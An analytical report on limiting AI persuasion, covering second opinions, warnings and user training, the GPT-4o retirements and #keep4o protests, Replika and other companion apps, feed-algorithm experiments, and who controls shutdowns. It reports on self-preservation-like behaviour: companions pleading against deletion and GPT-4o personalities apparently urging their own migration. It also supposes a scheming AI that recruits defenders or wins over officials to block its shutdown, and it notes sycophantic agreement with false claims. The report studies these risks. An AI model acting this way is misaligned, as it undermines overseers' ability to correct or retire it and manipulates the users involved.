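Users who keep repeating a false claim can also get the AI correcting them to agree. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests of seven models in which someone kept repeating one false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between affirming and rejecting it. A loyal believer who argues with a weaker model for long enough may get a quotation that seems to settle the matter. The best models almost never affirmed the statement, so the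 choice of second AI matters a good deal.

The greatest practical difficulty may be getting people to ask for a second opinion. Brooks already had Gemini open for work, but someone who handles everything through one assistant might tell that assistant to get the second opinion, and it would then write the question and summarise the answer. Making such checks the default could help, as encouragement did in Beijing. For example, an office could have a model from another company check any advice that would lead to a dismissal or a large payment, using the original documents instead of the first model's account of them.

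### Warnings and training

Learning to be wary of a chatbot takes people less effort than consulting a second AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some people a short notice before they talked with a chatbot about politics. It explained that developers or users can prompt such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. The notice did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

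"Half" may overstate the notice's effect. Orchinik and Rand also averaged the results in points on a 100-point scale instead of percentages. People who hadn't seen the notice moved by roughly 8 points, and the notice removed about 2 of those. The two averages weight topics differently, and the figure of 8 is very uncertain. By either measure, a paragraph of text that cost nothing to add had a worthwhile effect.

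Longer training can help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model going through its training. Afterwards they knew more about AI, and it persuaded them less in several realistic situations. Neither their greater knowledge nor any change in trust explained why they were harder to persuade.

Such measures may work partly because they make people argue back. When Tomaino told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued with it more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when their goal was to persuade it. The accusation that ChatGPT was biased also made people argue more. So "try to change its mind" might be better advice than "be careful", though nobody has compared the two.

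Wariness of AI can make people resist accurate corrections as well as false claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message weakened an accurate correction, and Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their notice would do the same. People need to be more suspicious of an AI that is misleading them than of one that could help.

With constant contact, a warning also has to keep working over many conversations. Orchinik and Rand showed theirs immediately before a single conversation and measured opinions immediately after it. Someone who sees the same warning every morning will soon stop reading it, and the company that runs the assistant decides whether it appears at all. Training at school or at work doesn't depend on that company. But the protection people gained from short lessons against misinformation shrank within weeks, while an assistant that has given good advice for a year keeps giving them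 reasons to be less careful.

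## What happens when the AI is changed, withdrawn or switched off?

Warnings and second opinions can weaken a persuader's influence, but the contact continues. Ending the contact would be more thorough, and this looks easier with an AI than with a movement whose members are scattered, because a company can end millions of conversations by changing a setting on its own servers.

Companies have already changed or withdrawn AIs that people loved. Some users fought hard to keep them, and the company sometimes gave in. As far as anyone knows, none of these AIs was campaigning for a party or hiding aims of its own, so these cases can't show what a determined persuader would do.

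### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Protests began within hours. OpenAI backed down in less than 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, though other accounts say it took days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said paying customers could keep the model, and that OpenAI would watch how many used it when deciding when to retire it.

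OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now let users adjust the warmth, that retiring GPT-4o would let the company concentrate on the models most people use, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

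The August protest therefore kept the model in use for another 190 days. That would be a long time for an AI that needed its supporters only until an election or a vote on its budget.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how loyal people were. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o after August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also begun switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models partway through, whichever model the user had picked, so people who came for comfort were getting less of what they wanted. Even so, most people who had used GPT-4o while it was the default seem to have carried on with whatever replaced it. An AI that stops being the default may lose most of its contact with people, even if a few of them are devoted to it.

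OpenAI retired GPT-4o as an old product and never told users that it had misled them about the world. A company that withdrew an AI for lying would presumably say so. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, such a notice followed by a rebuttal undid the persuasion, but those people had talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes. Someone who had confided in an AI for a year might decide that the company was lying.

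### How long the protest lasted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person mourned a character called Rui, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had treated the model as a partner in a creative business.

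Users' rights came up in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and 15% of the others. The share was 52% in posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

On that view, a provider could avoid much of the trouble by giving notice and offering alternatives. OpenAI did both in 2026, and the protest grew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, and finds that posting peaked around the February retirement. This larger protest failed, although a smaller one in August 2025 had succeeded. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had more to lose in August, when it had just taken away a widely used model and had nothing similar to offer.

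Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all interpretable posts were mainly about finding a substitute. These figures are rough, because Wu used a smaller AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and the hashtag mostly attracted people who wanted the model back. Wu's study may also not be fully independent of the campaign, whose website cited the same count of 61,846 posts three months before the paper appeared.

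Posting declined after February but had not stopped by the end of March. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it as an add-on. Organised resistance lasted at least nine months, including three after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. But neither Wu nor Lai followed individual users, so nobody knows whether most of them got over the loss within weeks while a small group kept campaigning. The average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times, which suggests that a committed core wrote a large share of the posts.

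The campaign also introduced its members to each other. Prisoners released from the Korean camps came home to people who rejected what their captors had taught, but someone who lost GPT-4o could spend every evening with others who missed it. If an AI's supporters form a community before it is removed, they can keep each other loyal to it afterwards. This weakens the argument that an AI's influence will fade once it is shut down.

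### Replika restores its old companions

The companion app Replika had faced a similar revolt in February 2023, when the company stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay. Some users considered themselves married to their companions, and many complained that the personality they knew had gone.

The company later let everyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. Anna Tong reported for Reuters that the chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, saw only one way to make up for the loss, which was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Travis Butterworth, a user in Denver who called his companion Lily Rose his wife, restored her at three in the morning, but then started to worry that the developers would forget about the old version.

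Replika's companions had stayed online throughout, and only their behaviour had changed. Users noticed at once and sided with the earlier version against the company. People may therefore not trust a corrected AI as they trusted the one it replaces, especially if they loved its manner and the correction changes that too. This could make it harder for a company to undo a lying AI's harm by retraining it, the way German radio reversed its own earlier influence in 1933. Changing only what the AI says about one subject might attract far less attention.

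Replika did not offer the old version to people who joined later, and they had much less reason to miss it because they had never known it. A provider that can stop new users from accessing a harmful AI can at least keep the number of people defending that AI from growing.

Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users mourned their companions as dead, while others tried to "reincarnate" them on a different service. Users who thought of the companion as a character or an idea could imagine moving it, but those who thought it belonged to one app could not. Most of the GPT-4o protesters Lai studied also thought their companion belonged to one app, so they focused on changing OpenAI's mind.

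### Had the AIs asked for help?

People might defend an AI because it asked them to or simply because they liked it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offers some evidence that GPT-4o did ask. The essay is based on hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, belonging to people who believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Such cases became common in April 2025. Many of these people went on to publish manifestos, campaign for AI rights, and share instructions for saving a personality so that it could reappear later. They also moved personalities to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text.

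All this began before OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o, so some of its users already had practice speaking up for an AI. But the author went looking for this pattern and can't say how common it was. The author also found few transcripts, so it is hard to tell who first proposed each project. Some personalities rejected the mystical ideas that the others shared, and seemed to be echoing their users.

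GPT-4o need not have had a plan or any goal connecting one conversation to the next. A model that has learned to please people will go along with those who enjoy discussing its inner life, and pleas for survival fit easily into such a conversation. Even without pleas, attachment might be enough to make users oppose a model's retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can have this effect.

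OpenAI faced the same protest whichever explanation is right, but the distinction matters more for a future AI that does have a plan. GPT-4o's defenders were people who happened to love it, whereas a scheming AI could choose its defenders, prepare them in advance and tell them when to act.

Companion apps provide clearer examples of AIs that discourage people from leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion, and of companions that said they were hurt by this or afraid of it. One user wrote that he suddenly worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. He had read that deleting his account would erase her, and he didn't want to risk it.

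Knox and colleagues use the term "empathic shutdown problem" for the wider danger that people will protect an AI that should be turned off. In the four-week attachment experiment, a friendlier AI made people slightly more inclined to think that AIs have feelings, which suggests that ordinary use could contribute to this problem even if no AI ever begs to be left on.

### Switching a feed on and off

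Protests show that people miss an AI, but not whether its influence on their opinions lasts after it is removed. In the large experiments that come closest to testing this, researchers switched off the algorithm behind a social media feed. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users saw a different mix of political posts and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

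The result would be the same whether the algorithm had never influenced anyone or its influence had lasted after it was removed. To tell these apart, researchers also need to switch an algorithm on for people who haven't been using it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did both in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered an algorithmic feed, which added posts from strangers and reordered the rest, and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The table compares people who had to switch with similar people who stayed on the same feed.

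| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shift towards conservative views on policy and news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Every change in the left-hand column is statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column is. The experiment was large enough to rule out a shift back of more than about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the shift that switching the algorithm on produced. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

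Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

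The algorithm had introduced people to human persuaders, and their contact with those persuaders continued, so these results don't show that persuasion lasts without contact. Experiments that took people off a platform fit this explanation. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and deactivation in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

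The asymmetry could also have arisen because people who had already chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older and better educated. Adjusting for these and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they liked to control what they read. The experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person, which would be the most direct test.

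An AI assistant could leave the same kind of residue. Over a year it might recommend a newsletter, a discussion group and a financial adviser, all of which share its politics. If its maker then shut it down, its users would still receive the newsletter. To end the contact fully, someone would have to find out whom the assistant had introduced its users to. The assistant's records might be the only evidence of this, and deleting them along with the AI would destroy it.

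Studies of individual quitters may also understate what withdrawing an AI from a whole country at once would achieve. Experiments on X have a similar limitation, because one person's feed changes while their friends' feeds stay the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead estimated the effect of a chronological feed across a whole network, and found that political debate became consistently less segregated.

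### Who holds the switch?

GPT-4o was close to an ideal case for turning an AI off. One company controlled it and could intervene in stages. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, redirected emotional conversations that September and retired the model the following February. Some OpenAI staff had no affection for GPT-4o, and Wu recounts that one posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The model's admirers were customers, who could complain and cancel their subscriptions but had no access to the servers.

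Even this removal was incomplete. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI told customers that the models would stay available through the API, a paid connection that lets programmers use a model in their own software. OpenAI dropped the most recent version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February, according to Wu, but kept one from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez found users trying to build their own GPT-4o at home using the API. These copies may not satisfy someone who wants Rui back, but a persuader doesn't need a perfect copy if a similar character can pass on the same message.

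A centrally controlled AI is easy to stop only for whoever controls it, and that provider may also be the persuader. A company or government that is using an obedient AI to win loyalty has no wish to switch it off. Someone else, such as a court, a regulator or a new government, has to force it to, or users have to leave on their own.

#### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it. Llama 3.1 70B, the model in the four-week attachment experiment, has 70 billion weights. They take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, so either version fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta can't recall the copies people already have, even if it stops offering the download.

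Like a scattered movement, a persuasive AI released in this way could not be stopped by closing one organisation. But most people use models through apps that somebody else hosts, and a government could put pressure on app stores and hosting companies. Contact would probably fall steeply for the general public and continue for a devoted minority, who would be the hardest to win back.

Publishing a model's weights helps people undo its persuasion in some ways. Independent researchers can examine the model for a hidden slant, and its original maker can't send new instructions to copies running on other people's machines. But nobody can send those copies a correction either. If the problem is the aims the model learned during training, each copy keeps them until its owner changes them.

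#### When supporters can block a shutdown

An AI is hardest to stop when the people with the power to stop it are among its supporters. GPT-4o's fans got its withdrawal reversed in days, and their only leverage was complaints and subscription fees. A minister, a board member or the head of a data centre could do much more, and it would take only a few of them.

The number of people an AI must win over to prevent its shutdown depends on who has to approve the decision. Suppose that five people must all agree before a company shuts an AI down, and that the AI has a one-in-ten chance of winning over each of them independently. The AI then has a 41% chance of winning over at least one, which would block the shutdown. If any one of the five could order the shutdown alone, the AI would have to win over all five, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000.

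Those odds change if the five all take advice from the same assistant, as with friends who all consult one AI. If the assistant persuades either all of them or none, the chance of a blocked shutdown is one in ten under both rules. Reserving the decision for people who don't use the AI, or who at least get advice about it from somewhere else, would help. The single-person rule could also let one frightened or bribed official cut off a service that hospitals rely on.

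Reliance on an AI can protect it even when nobody in charge is fond of it. If it runs a country's payroll and tax system, an official who fully believes it has been lying may still hesitate to turn it off. The official needs a working replacement, not more persuasion. OpenAI said it had a working replacement by February 2026. Having a tested replacement ready in advance would make a shutdown order much easier to carry out.

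### Rules about leaving

Knox and colleagues write that the harms of AI companionship are hard to address under existing law, and the first American laws on companions do little to make it easier for ordinary users to leave. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires providers to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break when the provider knows the user is a minor. Neither law expressly prohibits a companion from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

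Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require emotional companionship services to give users an easy way to leave, and would forbid obstructing them. Providers would also have to handle the end of a service properly, for example by giving notice. Rules like these could make it easier to leave a companion, but they wouldn't give users a reason to leave an AI they still believed.

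Companies could also design companions with an ending. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children. But some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved away, so the child could stop playing without feeling guilty. A companion app could write a similar farewell. Few companies that earn money from each month of use will want to do this, and an AI that relied on its users' loyalty would have even less incentive.
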